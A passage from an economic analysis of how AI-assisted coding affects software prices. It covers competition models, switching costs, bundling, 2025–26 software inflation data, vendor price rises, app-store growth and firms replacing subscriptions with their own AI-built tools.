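The model assumes that anyone who can pay the development cost can enter. But f has to include everything a new company must spend before it can compete, and writing the program may be the smaller part. Salesforce, for example, spends two and a half times as much on sales and marketing as on development. If the $10 in the example divided in the same proportions, development would be $2.86 and selling $7.14. Even if AI made development free, a third company would stay out and the price would still be $21. (This overstates the difficulty, because some selling costs, such as commissions, rise with the number of customers and belong in c.)

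In *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, Catovic (2026) models software producers who compete for a fixed amount of user attention and earn a fixed sum for each unit they capture. Cheaper development brings in more producers until the average profit is zero again. Because Catovic assumes the revenue per unit of attention rather than deriving it from competition, the model can't show whether prices fall. It does show how a saving in development costs can lead to more products, each with fewer users.

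The circle model also treats all products as equally good. If every user thinks one of the two original products is worth $9 a year more than the other, the same calculation gives prices of $24 and $18 instead of $21 each. A company with a long security record and a familiar name could have such an advantage over a new program with identical features. When Catovic allows quality to differ and popularity to attract more users, the average producer earns less and a few get most of the attention. Four sellers in such a market may compete much less than four equal sellers would.

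Everyone in the example buys one of the products, which requires the ideal product to be worth more than $31 to each user. Otherwise, users whose tastes are far from any product start to drop out. Salop shows that prices can respond perversely around this point, with an increase in costs lowering the price in the long run. By the same logic, a saving can raise it. When each company's price is limited by what its most distant users will pay, cheaper development brings in more products, so these users find something closer to their taste and companies can charge them more.

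#### Switching costs

The discussion so far has assumed that users can change products freely. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines a switching cost as an investment in the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. One of his examples is the time spent learning a computer program. Suppose four products sell for $11, but moving to another one would cost a user the equivalent of $8 a year in retraining and transferring files. If the products suit that user equally well, the current vendor can charge up to $19 before the user leaves.

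Locked-in customers are valuable, so companies compete to attract them with low initial prices and charge them more later, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later high price, so switching costs don't change the total a customer pays. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* finds that competition to lock in customers can be fiercer than ordinary competition. A saving in development could then reach new customers as an introductory discount while renewal prices rise for existing customers.

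Klemperer thinks buyers usually do less well than this. Most models imply that switching costs raise profits, and limited laboratory evidence supports this, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. A company that must charge old and new customers the same price also has a reason to keep that price high if it has many old customers. A new company can then win first-time buyers more easily, because it only has to beat the high price. So switching costs help a vendor keep its existing customers more than they help it win future ones, and a price cut may take years to reach existing subscribers.

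#### Network effects

Some software becomes more useful as more people use it. Colleagues and clients can exchange files easily, and other companies write add-ons for the most popular program. A new product may be cheaper and have better features but still fail, because a user who switches alone would lose these benefits.

How hard companies compete depends heavily on what users expect. If users could all agree to move to the best offer, companies would have to compete unusually hard, because the winner would get every user. But coordination is difficult, and Klemperer argues that users' expectations tend to favour established companies. In his example, if everyone believes Microsoft could always win back lost customers by improving its product, they may all choose Microsoft even if it never makes the improvement or lowers the price. He concludes that entry against a proprietary network is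 "often nearly impossible".

Compatibility weakens the network effect. If a new program can reliably open and save the established program's files, its users get most of the benefits of the larger network. Established companies therefore have a reason to make compatibility difficult, and AI-written code doesn't remove that incentive.

#### Quality

The example also assumes that quality stays the same, but companies may spend much of the saving on changing the product. Suppose an AI feature is worth $10 a year to every user and costs $4 to serve. A single seller facing a straight-line demand curve raises its price by $7, half of the extra value plus half of the extra cost, so users gain $3. In the circle model, if all companies add the feature, the price rises by only the $4 cost and users gain $6. Users can therefore be better off even when the price rises, and in this example they gain twice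 as much when rivals offer the same feature.

### Spending the saving on a bigger product

A company might spend its saving instead of keeping it. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* examines fixed costs that companies can't recover if they leave the market. Technology determines some of these costs, such as the minimum cost of a working product. Companies choose others, especially advertising and research, to make more people want what they sell.

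When companies can win customers from each other by spending more, each has to keep up with its rivals' spending. Cheaper programming may increase this pressure, since the same budget buys more features than before. In the example, each company could cut its spending from $10 to $2.50 per user in the market. If both instead spend the $7.50 difference on more features and marketing, f stays at $10, there are still two companies and the price is still $21. An entrant could reproduce the old program for $2.50, but by then users expect the added features.

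Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory and found support for most of its predictions. Where technology determines the fixed costs, markets can be less concentrated in a few companies than where companies escalate their spending, and the minimum level of concentration falls faster as the market grows. Because f is a cost divided by the number of users, four times as many users would have the same effect on f as a 75% cut in development cost. So if market growth doesn't bring in many new companies when advertising and research can escalate, cheaper coding with AI may not either. This evidence is indirect and thirty years old.

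Users may still gain from such a race, because they may prefer a much better product at $21 to the old one at $11. They would gain less if the money went to advertising. The growing list of features in Microsoft 365 fits this pattern, though it doesn't show how many of those features customers would have paid for.

### Charging by value instead of cost

Vendors that keep some control over their prices can also charge different users different amounts. *Versioning Information*, a chapter of Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's book *Information Rules*, describes value-based pricing, which sets a price according to what each customer is willing to pay. Sellers rarely know this for each person, but they can offer several versions of the product and let customers choose among them, which Shapiro and Varian call versioning.

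In notes to the book, Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of an emailed newsletter that costs nothing to reproduce. A hundred impatient readers would pay $20 for it on Wednesday, and a thousand patient ones would pay $6. The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600 from all 1,100 readers. If the publisher also offers a Friday edition, which both kinds of reader value at $5, it can charge $20 for Wednesday and $5 for Friday, and collect $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000. The impatient readers now pay more than three times as much for the same newsletter, although no cost has changed.

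Microsoft's $3 plan for frontline workers and its $39 E3 plan are versions in this sense. The difference in price probably depends much more on what the two groups will pay than on what either plan cost to develop. A fall in development cost therefore gives Microsoft no particular reason to narrow the difference, though a rival could give it one by offering something close to E3 for less.

Bundling, which means selling several products together at one price, can also raise revenue without any change in costs. For example, a writer might value a word processor at $12 and a spreadsheet at $4, while an accountant values them the other way round. If the programs are sold separately, the seller earns most by charging $12 for each, which brings in $24 because each customer buys only one. Both customers value the pair at $16, so a bundle at that price sells to both and brings in $32, the most they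 would pay. *Bundling Information Goods* shows more generally that one price for a bundle can be the most profitable choice when additional copies cost nothing.

AI features weaken the case for bundling because each additional use costs the seller money. If each program in the example cost $5 per customer to serve, the bundle would earn $32 − $20 = $12, while separate sales would earn $24 − $10 = $14. The bundle would lose money on the accountant's word processor, which costs $5 to supply but is worth only $4 to the accountant.

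Running costs also affect how vendors version their products. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* derives its rule for products whose variable cost is the same at every quality level. A premium version that runs a larger AI model doesn't meet this condition because it costs more to run, so its price has to cover the extra cost as well as reflect the difference in value. This gives vendors a reason to include AI features that are cheap to run in the main subscription and charge separately for expensive ones, as Microsoft does with Copilot Chat and the full Copilot licence.

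## What has happened to the prices of ordinary software?

The official price of consumer software in the United States fell almost without a break for about 25 years, then began to rise faster than ever before in late 2025. In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a US Federal Reserve note, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) calculate that prices in this category had been falling by an average of 5.3% a year, then rose at an annualised rate of 73% from November 2025 to March 2026. Prices rose about 20% over those four months, which would compound to 73% if the same pace lasted a year.

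These figures come from the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the inflation measure the Federal Reserve targets. Software makes up only 1.2% of the core index, which leaves out food and energy. But it contributed about two thirds of a percentage point of the 4.4% annualised core inflation over those months, and more than half of the inflation in core goods. GSFM's *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation* (2026), an investment firm's commentary, gives a similar share for the six months to April and attributes the increase to soaring demand for AI and computing power.

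The surge ended in the spring. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects the underlying prices, the index was unchanged in May, rose by 2.3% in June and rose by 0.5% in July, when it stood 21.2% above its level a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) then shows a fall of 2.2% in August, a rise of 0.4% in September and a fall of 1.5% in October. Taken together, these changes leave the index about 0.6% lower in October than in April. A single month means little, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) puts the standard error of the monthly change at 1.27 percentage points. (There is no 12-month rate for October 2026, because a lapse in government funding stopped the survey in October 2025.)

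So prices jumped over about five months and then stayed roughly at the new level, which is still low by historical standards. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* shows the index falling from about 250 in 2000 to about 65 in 2025. Even after rising by a quarter, it would be only a third of its 2000 level.

### What the category contains

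The Bureau of Economic Analysis takes the software prices in its PCE index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index (CPI), but the two agencies define "computer software and accessories" differently.

In the CPI, the category covers conventional programs, mobile apps, video games, flash drives and blank discs, but not other accessories such as keyboards and webcams. In the PCE index, the category is 84% software publishers' output and 16% data processing and hosting services sold to consumers, with no flash drives or discs.

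The agencies also have very different estimates of how much people spend. The CPI relies on a survey in which households reported spending an average of $27.52 on software, $3.48 on apps and $3.75 on portable memory in 2024, or about $35 in total. The PCE index relies on businesses' reports of their sales to individuals, which came to $94.7 billion in 2017, or roughly $750 per American household.

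Part of the difference may come from software that people buy for their work. Businesses may report it as sales to individuals, while the household survey asks people to leave it out. People may also forget to report small payments. A Microsoft 365 Personal subscription costs $99.99 a year, so $35 looks low even as an average that includes many households that buy no software.

Because of this difference, the category has about 34 times as much weight in core PCE as in core CPI. An error in the price data that would hardly matter in the CPI becomes important in the PCE index, where the Bureau of Economic Analysis applies the same data to much more spending.

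### How much of the rise comes from flash drives?

Barbarino and colleagues looked up the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that their average price had risen by 69% since November 2025. AI data centres use large amounts of the same kind of memory chip. Blank disc prices changed much less: DVDs fell 1%, CDs were flat and Blu-ray discs rose 10%. The note weights the four products equally, giving an average rise of 19.5% over four months, or 71% annualised.

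The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish the weight of these accessories in the CPI category, so the note estimates it in two ways. Household spending suggests a weight of 11%. A statistical model of how closely the category has followed producer prices for software and for storage devices gives 30% for the period since January 2024, but it explains only about a third of the variation.

With a weight of 30%, accessories contribute 21 of the 73 percentage points. According to the note, subtracting them leaves 52%, so the mismatch between the two baskets explains about a quarter of the category's contribution to inflation.

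This conclusion is misleading because the 52 points are what software contributed to the rise, not the rate at which software prices rose. Software has the other 70% of the weight, so its prices must have risen at a rate of 52 / 0.7, or 74%, which the note also gives. That is slightly faster than the prices of accessories rose. If the Bureau of Economic Analysis had used an index of software alone, it would have measured about the same increase.

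The decision to weight the four products equally matters much more, because people probably spend more on flash drives than on blank CDs. The rise in software prices follows from

20% = (accessories' weight × their price rise) + (software's weight × its price rise)

The table solves this for software under four combinations of assumptions.

| Weight of accessories | Equal mix of flash drives and discs (up 19.5%) | Flash drives only (up 69%) |
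|---|---|---|
| 11% | Software up 20% | Software up 14% |
| 30% | Software up 20% | Software down 1% |

Software prices may have risen by a fifth in four months, or not at all. The estimate of no increase is extreme, since it combines the high weight with a basket that contains no discs. An increase of around 14% seems more plausible, because the 11% weight comes from the survey that the Bureau uses to choose its sample. But local samples are small, so a few flash drives in one city can affect the national figure.

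### Why better software can look like dearer software

Statisticians usually measure price changes by following the same item from month to month (the matched-model approach). With boxed software, this method also captured some of the improvement in quality. Suppose a program costs $100, and the publisher releases a better version at the same price. Shops then have to discount the old version, say to $80, to sell it. The index follows the old version and falls by 20%, which is roughly what the improvement is worth to buyers.

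When a publisher improves subscription software, the new version replaces the old one for everyone. If the price stays at $100, the price index doesn't change, even though users have a better program. If the publisher then raises the price to $110, the index rises by the full 10%, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no explicit quality adjustment for software.

If subscribers on a flat fee use an AI feature more each month, the vendor's serving cost rises, and the vendor may raise the fee to cover it. The index then records a higher price for the same plan, although part of the increase pays for more AI use.

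The loss of the old discounts could well explain why software prices stopped their long fall, but it doesn't easily explain a 20% jump in four months. Publishers spent more than a decade moving to subscriptions, and the index had already flattened in early 2024.

To estimate what better quality could explain, Barbarino and colleagues turned to AI benchmarks. They compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over roughly the same months and found an average improvement of 39.4% across 117 comparisons. They then assumed that a quarter of this carried over to consumer software, which would make the average program about 10% better in four months, or 33% annualised. The adjusted change in software prices is therefore

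1.743 / 1.326 − 1 = 31%

at an annualised rate, instead of 74%. If half of the benchmark gain carried over, almost nothing would be left of the increase. (The note's headline figures for the whole category are lower, at 22% and 1%, because they also subtract the accessories without giving their weight to software.)

These illustrate how large the error could be, and the note acknowledges that benchmarks are an imperfect guide. A model that solves 39% more problems in a coding test isn't worth 39% more to someone who uses it to write letters. Even the assumption of a quarter is generous, because it applies to the whole category, and Anthropic's new model didn't make video games or tax programs 10% better over the winter.

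In the note's most drastic scenario, prices really kept falling by 5.3% a year and the whole difference is measurement error. This scenario puts an upper limit on the error but isn't evidence that prices fell.

### What publishers charge

The producer price index measures what sellers receive, including from business customers, so it is closer to what companies pay. It also doesn't count flash drives as software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) covers application software, such as office programs. Separate series cover system software, such as operating systems, and all software publishers together.

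| Producer prices | December 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Application software | +8.0% |
| System software | −8.0% |
| All software publishers | −1.3% |

The overall index was still 1% below its December level in May, so publishers as a group weren't charging more, even while the consumer index was surging. Prices for application software, which most people have in mind when they complain about subscriptions, did rise, but by less than half as much as the consumer index.

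Nearly all of that increase came in January and February, and prices fell slightly in March and April. Barbarino and colleagues see similar patterns in 2023 and 2024 and suggest that software companies tend to raise prices around the new year. Even so, the four-month rise to March 2026 was the largest since at least 2015.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics index of software publishers' prices, which started at 100 in December 1997, stood at 97.6 in January 2026. Consumer prices in general roughly doubled over those 28 years, so software became cheaper relative to other things, but far more slowly than the consumer index for software suggests.

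Buyers who renew a subscription may face steeper price rises than the average. Vertice put price rises at renewal at 13.2% in March 2026. But Vertice sells software-purchasing services and gains customers when companies worry about renewal prices. Its figure also measures something different from the producer index, which includes operating systems and sales to new customers.

### What four vendors did

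Price lists are easier to interpret than an index because the product is known. The table gives US prices per user per month for business plans billed annually.

| Plan | Date of change | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace Business Standard | January 2025 | $12 | $14 | 17% |
| Notion Business | May 2025 | $15 | $20 | 33% |
| Salesforce Sales Cloud Enterprise | August 2025 | $165 | $175 | 6% |
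| Microsoft 365 E3 | July 2026 | $36 | $39 | 8% |

Google and Notion, which makes a program for shared notes and documents, both explained their price increases by saying that AI features they had sold as an optional extra were now part of the plan. Salesforce cited continuing innovation and the value its products give to customers, and Microsoft similarly pointed to the value of its whole suite. None of the four attributed its increase to software becoming more expensive to write.

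Google's price fell for customers who already bought the Gemini add-on and rose for those who didn't. A firm that had been paying $20 per user for the add-on went from $32 to $14 per user, a cut of 56%. A firm that had decided against Gemini went from $12 to $14 and now had it included. Google could offer the first firm such a large cut because it raised the base price by $2 for everybody, including the many customers who had never bought the add-on.

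#### The Australian case

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 consumer plans. The annual price of the Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

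Microsoft still offered a third option, a Classic plan without Copilot at the old price. According to the regulator, subscribers only found out about it if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to customers who moved to the Classic plan.

The case concerns what Microsoft told its customers, and companies are generally free to raise their prices. The Classic plan also helps measure prices, because it is the same product without the AI. Microsoft charged the extra A$50 for Copilot and the other additions. A statistician who tracked the Classic plan would record no price change, while one who tracked the Personal plan would record a 46% rise.

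If Microsoft had offered both plans openly, the number of people choosing each would have shown how many thought Copilot was worth A$50. As it is, the number who stayed on the more expensive plan mostly shows that people don't try to cancel software they need.

### A 10% rise with an AI assistant

A hypothetical plan has 1,000 subscribers and goes from $20 to $22 a month when the vendor adds an AI assistant. For 300 subscribers the assistant is worth $6 a month. The other 700 never open it. The quality-adjusted price change is

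(new price − value of the improvement) / old price − 1

For the 300, the adjusted price falls by 20%, since (22 − 6) / 20 − 1 = −0.20. The assistant is worth nothing to the other 700, so they face the full 10% increase. Averaged over all subscribers, the assistant is worth $1.80, and the adjusted price rises by 1%.

That 1% is a reasonable figure for a national index, but no individual subscriber saw a 1% change. The 300 gain $4 each a month, or $1,200 in total, and the 700 lose $2 each, or $1,400 in total, so subscribers as a group are $200 a month worse off.

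In practice, statisticians have to estimate what the assistant is worth to each person. They could use the price at which the vendor used to sell it separately. If that price was $5, the adjusted price falls by 15%. This badly overstates the benefit, because 700 subscribers could have bought the assistant for $5 and didn't. In Google's case the method fails. Subtracting the $20 add-on from the new price of $14 gives −$6, which would mean that Google pays people to use its email.

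Statisticians can instead deduct what the improvement costs to supply, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics has long done for cars. If the assistant costs the vendor an average of $1 per subscriber, the adjusted price rises by 5%. This cost is hard to estimate for AI because it depends on how much people use the assistant and on what it costs to run a model, which can change within months.

| Method | Price change |
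|---|---|
| No adjustment | +10% |
| Cost of supplying the assistant ($1) | +5% |
| Average value to subscribers ($1.80) | +1% |
| Former price of the add-on ($5) | −15% |

All four results describe the same plan in the same month. The Bureau's current method for software gives the first.

The vendor could also have kept the old plan at $20 and charged $22 only for the version with the assistant. The 300 would still gain $4 each, and no customer would lose. But the vendor would collect $20,600 a month instead of $22,000. It would give up $1,400, the extra $2 a month from each person who never opens the assistant, so it has a good reason not to advertise the cheaper plan.

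### Which causes can the data separate?

General inflation is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. The CPI for all items rose by about 1.9% from November to March, compared with 20% for software and accessories. In the year to July, the increases were 3.4% and 21.2%. Inflation could explain a larger share of the smaller increases by individual vendors, such as Salesforce's 6%.

Higher memory prices certainly pushed up the consumer index, but how much depends on the weight of flash drives in the index, which only the Bureau of Labor Statistics knows. Later data suggest that memory wasn't driving the index by the summer. Prices of computers and peripherals, which also contain memory, rose by about 9% from June to October, while prices of software and accessories fell by about 3%. This is weak evidence, since chip costs may take longer to affect laptop prices than flash drive prices. Flash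 drives can't be responsible for any of the 8% rise in the producer index for application software.

GSFM's explanation, a shortage of computing power for AI, is plausible for products that run in data centres. But the producer price of data processing and hosting has risen by an average of only 1.9% a year since the pandemic, about one percentage point faster than before. A vendor that spends a fifth of its revenue on hosting would need to raise its prices by about 0.4% a year to cover that increase. Because 1.9% is an average over several years, hosting prices could have jumped recently. AI features also use far more computing power per request than ordinary hosting does.

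The evidence that AI features raised prices comes from the vendors. Google and Notion tied their increases directly to AI, and Microsoft did so in part. The official indexes can't confirm this link, because the Bureau doesn't reveal which programs it tracks or whether they gained AI features. The indexes also can't show how much of an increase buyers would have accepted if they could have declined the AI features.

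Market power is the hardest cause to identify, because a price rise could cover a higher serving cost or increase the margin, and vendors don't publish what the AI features cost to run for the average seat. If Microsoft spends $3 a month on the additions to an E3 seat, the increase only covers its costs, but if it spends 50 cents, most of the increase is margin. The way vendors bundle AI does suggest some market power, because if customers could switch easily, a rival would offer the old product at the old price to everyone who didn't want the assistant.

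These series also can't show whether cheaper programming has held prices down. AI coding might save vendors about 5% of revenue. Even if they passed all of that on to customers, the effect would be smaller than the 8% by which application and system software prices moved in opposite directions in a single quarter.

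## Do cheaper alternatives force established vendors to cut prices?

In the circle model, doubling the number of sellers from two to four halved the markup, but only because each newcomer won an equal share of the customers. A lot of new software has appeared since coding agents spread in early 2025, but it puts pressure on established vendors only if people use it instead of what they already pay for.

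### Twice as many apps, hardly any more downloads

The surge is clearest in Apple's App Store. The number of new apps a year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% to nearly 600,000 in 2025, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower (Tilley, 2026, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*). (Vibe coding means having an AI write a program from a description.) About 560,000 more followed in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Downloads rose by just 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). These estimates are rough, and for the first quarter Sensor Tower puts growth at 84% while a competitor, Appfigures, puts it at 60% (MacStories, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*).

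In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the use of new apps by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's releases collected in their first three months. The total was flat or falling for iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome extensions, although releases had picked up in all three. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

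Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps gave consumers neither new hits nor apps better suited to their individual tastes. The conclusion about tastes seems too strong. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with that many ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better. But the new apps as a group attracted no more use than earlier new apps had, so they probably took few customers from established apps.

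The data cover only about a year of coding agents, and a good product can take longer than three months to attract users. TechSpot (2026) also reports that people with little or no coding experience account for most of the surge, and many of them may not want to run a software business.

Consumer spending on apps other than games rose by 14.6% to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Generative AI apps were the main source of growth, according to Schwarzenbach (2026) in *App Store-Umsätze*.

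App stores provide little evidence about business software. Malo and colleagues therefore chose 12 commercial products, such as Photoshop, Notion and Postman, and searched for open-source programs that could replace them. They found 575 candidates, a third of them created since February 2025. The total is an upper limit because they matched some programs by keyword.

Few of the tracked alternatives have many users. Among Mac users who install programs through Homebrew, AppFlowy has 2.4% as many installs as Notion, which it imitates. Bruno, an alternative to Postman for testing how programs exchange data, has 54% as many installs as Postman. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and Postman's own installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

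The most striking newcomer is the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source programs meant to compete with Photoshop, Word, Excel and other well-known products. It grew to 2.6 million lines of code, much of it written by AI, in 12 days of public development in the autumn of 2026. According to the project's own roadmaps, the median program is 50% ready for real work.

### Customers who build their own

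Established vendors can also face competition from customers who build their own software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build the functionality itself. Retool, which sells tools for building internal software, found that 35% of the 817 people it surveyed had already replaced at least one product. Neither percentage measures the amount of money involved, and an organisation that skipped one minor feature counts as much as one that replaced its accounting system.

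Other evidence suggests that replacement is still a small part of the market. Malo and colleagues cite Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of programmers, in which only 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team. In the US national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves slipped from 14.0% to 13.3%. (Statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would miss the same staff building more.)

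The best-known replacements involve customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a firm's customers and sales. Greenleaf Management, a property manager with about 55 employees, replaced Salesforce with its own application and saves around $100,000 a year, a partner told The Information (*How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce*). The new application costs about $300 a month to maintain. That amount would buy only a few hours of a programmer's time, so it probably excludes the work of Greenleaf's own staff.

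In a larger case, the health insurer Curative cancelled a $600,000-a-year Salesforce contract after two months of building its own software, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Turner, a Curative executive, later told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that maintenance was one of the most challenging parts, but he still thought building was worth it for most businesses of any reasonable scale.

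Other companies built their own replacement and then went back to the vendor. CRM Switch, a consultancy, describes a sales team of two that built a CRM with Claude in a weekend. When a rule for assigning customers failed, only the engineer who had built the system could fix it, and a potential customer went unanswered for three days. The team also had to write its own connections to its email and data tools, all of which HubSpot, an established CRM, already supported, so it returned to HubSpot. ybrikman (2026) passes on a similar story about a company that replaced Linear, a project-tracking program, and then resubscribed because maintenance was taking time from its real work.

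The payments company Klarna is a poor example of a business replacing Salesforce and Workday with AI, though it is often cited as one. Mitchell (2024), in *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*, found that it had moved its personnel records to Deel, another subscription product, and its CRM to a mixture of bought and in-house tools. According to CX Today, Klarna's chief executive later confirmed that the company had not replaced the software with a language model. OnlyCFO suggests in *Build vs Buy* that Klarna may have decided to leave Salesforce as early as 2022.

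Success stories also tend to be published early, before most of the maintenance is due, and sometimes by interested parties. Lovable, for example, says that Atonom, a start-up that used its tool, replaced a $40,000 Salesforce contract with a system that costs $1,200 a year. This account is widely repeated, but novlinigtm points out in *Why “Vibecoding Your Own CRM” Almost Never Works* that an Atonom executive has put the old contract at about $30,000.

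### Five years of ownership

A hypothetical firm pays $40,000 a year for a CRM and considers building its own. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and the subscription price stays the same. The table excludes the work of adding users and correcting records because it has to be done in either case.

| Cost over five years | Buy | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $200,000 | – |
| Building and testing (300 hours, plus $2,000 of tokens) | – | $32,000 |
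| Moving data and retraining staff | – | $10,000 |
| Hosting ($100 a month) | – | $6,000 |
| Security reviews ($5,000 a year) | – | $25,000 |
| Maintenance (5 hours a week) | – | $130,000 |
| Expected cost of failures (a 5% chance each year of losing $50,000) | – | $12,500 |
| Total | $200,000 | $215,500 |

When all costs are counted, building the software costs slightly more than the $40,000 annual subscription, even though hosting it costs only $1,200 a year. The result depends mostly on maintenance, and the two options break even when maintenance takes about 4.4 hours a week.

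If better AI halved the cost of building and testing, the firm would save $16,000, barely enough to make building the cheaper choice. Halving the maintenance cost would save $65,000. A coding agent that can keep a program running for years would therefore threaten vendors much more than one that writes the first version faster.

Building is more likely to save money for larger firms, because most of its costs don't depend on the number of users. A firm with a quarter as many seats would pay the vendor $50,000 over five years, less than the $85,500 that building costs before any maintenance. Curative's contract would have cost $3 million over the same period, enough to employ three people full-time at $100 an hour.

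A very simple tool can be worth replacing even when it is cheap. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes a service that displayed customer testimonials on a web page. The replacement copied only the one function in use, and a page of old testimonials needs hardly any maintenance. At $100 an hour, the 20 minutes of work would pay for itself in a little over three months.

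### Which tools became more expensive?

If customers' option to build their own software limits prices, programs that are easy to copy should have had smaller price rises. Ranking Atlas, a company that compiles software data, compared the lowest monthly price of 65 tools in January 2020 and in 2026. It also judged whether a customer could use AI to replicate the tools in each category. IT-Online (2026) gives the median price changes for nine of the 12 categories.

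| Category | Median price change, 2020–2026 | Ranking Atlas's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | +81% | Hard to copy |
| Personnel management | +67% | Hard to copy |
| Marketing | +58% | An exception to the pattern |
| Accounting | +53% | Hard to copy |
| Customer support | +50% | Hard to copy |
| Project management | +2% | Easy to copy |
| CRM | 0% | Easy to copy |
| Developer tools | 0% | Easy to copy |
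| Visual design | −39% | Easy to copy |

The gap is large, but the classification is Ranking Atlas's own and not entirely consistent. Ranking Atlas counts project management as easy to copy, yet the same article describes Asana, a project management program, as one of the tools AI has not yet replicated. It explains the marketing exception by switching costs, but the same explanation could be given for almost any category that didn't fit the theory.

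The sample is also small, averaging about five tools per category. It includes only tools with comparable entry-level plans in both years and excludes vendors that changed their pricing model, some of which may have done so in response to AI. Entry-level prices can also stay flat while other plans become more expensive. For example, Salesforce raised the price of its Enterprise plan by 6% in 2025, but the median CRM price in this comparison didn't change.

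The more serious problem is that the comparison has only two dates, so it can't show when the categories diverged, and coding agents spread only in the last year or so of the period. Asana has charged $10.99 since 2020, so AI can't explain why its price stayed flat in the first few years. Prices were already rising by about 5% a year from 2009 to 2019, according to Capiche's *The Software Inflation Rate, from 2009 to 2020*. Six more years at that rate would have added 34%, so the categories with large rises exceeded the old trend and the others fell well short of it.

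Ordinary competition could explain much of this. CRM and project management had many similar products long before AI could write such software, while a firm that changes its accounting system has to move years of records. Toolradar (2026), which tracks list prices, also finds several of the steepest recent cuts in crowded categories such as CRM. The price of Follow Up Boss, a CRM for estate agents, fell from $58 to $17.

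More recent price lists show no general fall. Costbench's *The Software Pricing Index* (2026) followed 200 records from February to July 2026 and found 55 price increases, 48 decreases and 145 unchanged records. In Toolradar's data, the median increase was 22% and the median decrease was 21%.

### Why software shares fell

Investors expected worse for established vendors. In early 2026, software shares fell about 15% within a few weeks, to about 25% below their 12-month high, according to Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026). (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent and use online.) The immediate trigger was the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which made investors worry that AI could replicate what established programs do.

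A share price reflects profits expected over many years, so it can fall sharply while customers go on paying the same. In a simple formula for the value of a company,

value = next year's profit / (required return − expected growth)

A company that expects a profit of $100 million, growing by 5% a year, is worth $2 billion to investors who require a 10% return. If they come to expect growth of 3.3%, its value falls by 25%, to about $1.5 billion, even though the company has not cut prices for any customer.

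Bain gives several reasons to expect slower growth besides lost pricing power. A customer might buy 450 seats instead of 500 and let an AI agent do the rest of the work. Companies are also moving money from ordinary software to AI projects, and AI features make software more expensive to supply. Fewer seats and higher costs would both hurt shareholders without lowering the price of a seat.

Customers mostly stayed in the months that followed. When share prices fell, Bain estimated that average gross retention, the percentage of existing revenue that vendors keep before counting extra sales, was around 90% or better. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT departments and other internal services, reported a renewal rate of 97% for the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*. Around the start of September, Salesforce reported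 quarterly revenue of $11 billion and its strongest quarter in four years, according to Columbus' *Software isn't dying, it's being repriced* (2026). Microsoft's gross margin slipped in early 2026, but the company attributed this to AI computing, not lower prices.

Investors could still be right despite these results, because renewal rates change slowly. If contracts last three years, only about a third of customers can leave in any one year. A customer can also renew but use much less. PYMNTS reports that the drug company Sanofi is cutting its use of ServiceNow by 80% with agents it built itself, and aims to save at least $10 million a year. If many large customers did the same, ServiceNow could keep nearly all of them and still lose a lot of revenue.

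### What customers pay for besides code

The case for established vendors is that they sell more than the program. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that large companies buy software mainly to transfer risk. If a personnel system breaks a privacy rule, the customer wants a supplier that has already passed the relevant audits and will deal with the problem. SaaStr, an events and media business for the software industry that has built many of its own tools, similarly argues that a company that builds its own CRM has to arrange its own security tests, encryption, access controls and audit logs.

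CRM Switch reports that the head of one software company built a CRM in an afternoon and then had his technical staff review it. They found weak login protection, unencrypted customer data and no record of who had changed anything. AI can help fix such faults, but someone still has to know to look for them and take responsibility afterwards.

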